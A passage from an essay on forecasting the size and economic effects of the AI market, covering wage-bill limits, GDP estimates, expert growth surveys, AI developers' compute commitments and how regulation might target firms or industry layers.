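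All four older markets sold to people and companies with limited budgets for communication and computing. AI may replace labor, so the upper limit on its market could be the wage bill. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research institute, workers start with 60 percent of income. At that share, US output of about $34 trillion a year implies a wage bill of roughly $20 trillion, a hundred times the current generative AI market.

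That figure is an addressable market, like Merrill Lynch's $160 billion for cloud computing in 2008, and few buyers would pay a machine as much as the person it replaced. Suppose AI can do a quarter of the work. If developers can charge half the wage, then

$20 trillion × 25% × 50% = $2.5 trillion

If competition pushes the price of AI's work down to a tenth of the wage, the market for the same amount of work is $500 billion instead of $5 trillion. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a few percent of the value they create, which supports the lower figure.

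AI may also speed up its own development, which no mobile phone ever did. A diffusion curve assumes that the product stays roughly the same while people adopt it. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. Suppose the market doubles in a year and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The time needed for endless doublings is

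1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 years

Something would have to stop this growth before the fourth year, but by then a forecaster using an ordinary S-curve would have missed most of it.

The evidence that AI can do its own research is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) take the possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. This result is from 2026 and could change quickly, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

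AI resembles the older markets most in how organizations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the newer piece, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful next step is to ask how to speed up the trials. Kapoor and colleagues neither expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles nor treat existing institutions as fixed.

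The record of older markets supports the view that organizations will be slow to adopt AI. Companies that planned to trade online in 1999 kept their old electronic links for years, and IT departments moved to the cloud more slowly than Forrester expected. But AI companies' revenue has far exceeded forecasts even though adoption has lagged, so slow organizations can delay AI's effects on the economy without holding down AI developers' sales.

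You and Bye put the disagreement as a choice. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling their combined revenue, then six years after August 2026 it would be

$105 billion × 3⁶ ≈ $77 trillion

which is about two-thirds of today's world economy. They call this a very naive calculation. Their point is that either growth slows within about six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

The choice is sound, but revenue growth could still slow at $300 billion or at $10 trillion. The first would make AI another large technology market, while the second would change most people's jobs. You and Bye think the answer depends partly on whether revenue comes from better models or from more people adopting existing ones. Adoption slows after a few years, while revenue from better models can keep growing as long as the models improve. Some forecasters wrongly expected mobile phone growth to slow in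 1995, and others wrongly expected internet traffic to keep doubling every three months, so neither expecting a slowdown nor expecting growth to continue deserves much trust on its own.

### Revenue, GDP and productivity

A forecast of AI revenue is a poor guide to economic growth. If a company pays $100 for an AI translation instead of $100 to a translation agency, AI revenue rises and GDP does not. GDP rises if the AI costs less or does more than the agency and the translators find other useful work. GDP also excludes imports, which matters a lot for AI because most of its equipment comes from abroad.

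Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment in them, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports:

1.3% × 25% ≈ 0.3%

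The full model gives roughly the same figure for the rise in GDP. The stock market boom that came with the buildout made shareholders richer and led them to spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate.

Some estimates are much larger. The investment firm Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes to AI investment 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of economic growth over three quarters. Apollo appears to count the spending without subtracting imports. If so, its figure measures how much companies spent on AI, and American output rose by less. Furman's is the better estimate of the effect on GDP, though, as Furman points out, it comes from a single model.

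Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view on productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small effects on jobs and productivity so far, and that most companies use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in productivity began before generative AI spread.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year, only modestly above official forecasts of about 2 percent. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario they expected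 growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1.0 to 7.0 percent. The economy would double in about 70 years at the bottom of that range and in about ten at the top.

Karger and colleagues asked separately about AI's abilities and about the economy, so they could work out why the experts disagreed. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. This matches the revenue survey, where people forecast AI's test scores well and its sales badly. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey pointed to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. But their forecasts may be too cautious, because AI forecasters have mostly erred on the low side since 2022.

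Economists elsewhere are also fairly optimistic. In an October 2026 *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, 54 percent expected many or nearly all of the G20 countries to gain significantly from AI over ten years (冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). This majority expects growth to spread beyond the countries that develop the models.

People inside AI companies expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several of their predictions, including 10 to 15 percent a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Korinek and colleagues reach 15 percent growth in 2030 in their "extreme" scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and labor's share of income falls to 45 percent.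 In their "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ mainly because of their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two studies from 2024 that used the same formula. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, or 7 to 19 times as much. Damodaran and Gurley also disagreed about Uber mainly because they used different inputs.

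### The cost of being late

Companies have to buy computing power before they know how much of it they can sell. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases by the end of September 2026, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first twelve months. The other $381 billion averages about $117 billion a year over the following 39 months. Its run rate in October was $81 billion. Some contracts require it to pay for capacity it does not use.

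The table shows the effect of a delay in which revenue stays flat for one or two years before growth begins. It again assumes, for illustration, that Anthropic's run rate was $75 billion at the end of September and that the company expects growth of 50 percent a year.

| Growth begins | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 ($ billion) | Commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 851 | 53% |
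| One year late | 581 | 78% |
| Two years late | 426 | 106% |

In the last case, Anthropic would owe more for computing than it took in, before paying any staff. Yet its forecast would be wrong only about when the market would reach the expected size. European phone companies were in a similar position when they bought 3G licenses years before customers wanted mobile internet.

The table probably overstates the danger. Revenue is unlikely to stop growing suddenly, some of the contracts may be flexible, and if a data center opens late, the payments for it may start late too. Ordering too little computing power is also expensive, since renting it at short notice contributed to Anthropic's loss in the third quarter.

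One company's delay would spread to its suppliers. Oracle forecasts that its cloud revenue will grow from $10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, based on signed contracts. Mauboussin found no precedent for that either, and Oracle will collect the revenue only if its customers can pay. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, more than the $1 trillion of AI revenue assumed for 2030 in the example. Some of the equipment will serve other uses, but the builders seem to be counting on a market in the upper half of the range.

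In Furman's model, if the boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which is not a recession. Macroeconomists surveyed in November 2026 were more worried. They named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, although their most common answer for when it would start was 2029 or later (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026).

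### Rules for named firms and rules for layers

Governments also make forecasts when they decide which companies a rule should cover. In January 2026, a rule aimed at the largest AI developer would have named OpenAI, whose revenue run rate was more than twice Anthropic's. By the middle of the year, Anthropic had overtaken it. The two companies' combined revenue grew throughout, so a rule for all model developers would have covered the right companies without anyone guessing which would lead.

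Officials can immediately apply a rule that names firms, small companies escape the paperwork, and nobody has to argue about who counts as a model developer. When two companies have most of a layer's revenue, as now, a short list covers nearly all of it. But the list needs review, perhaps several times a year at current growth rates.

A revenue threshold avoids the need for a list of companies, but it raises the problem of market size again. A rule for developers with more than $10 billion of annual revenue would have covered only OpenAI in January 2026. The threshold was then a third of the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, and by August it was less than a tenth. If growth continues, such a rule will reach companies it was not meant to cover, unless the threshold rises with the market. The rule would also have to specify an accounting method, because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales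 through cloud companies differently.

Rules for one layer of an industry can also miss the companies that come to matter. A rule written for computer makers in 1981 would have covered IBM and every company that copied its machines, but not Microsoft or Intel. In 2011, Forrester expected little from rented servers, and a government that shared its view might have regulated online software and ignored Amazon. A rule for one layer is safer than a rule for one firm, but it still depends on a forecast of which layer will matter. Lawmakers who doubt that forecast could apply the same threshold to chips, cloud computing, models and applications, though they would then regulate some companies that turn out not to matter.
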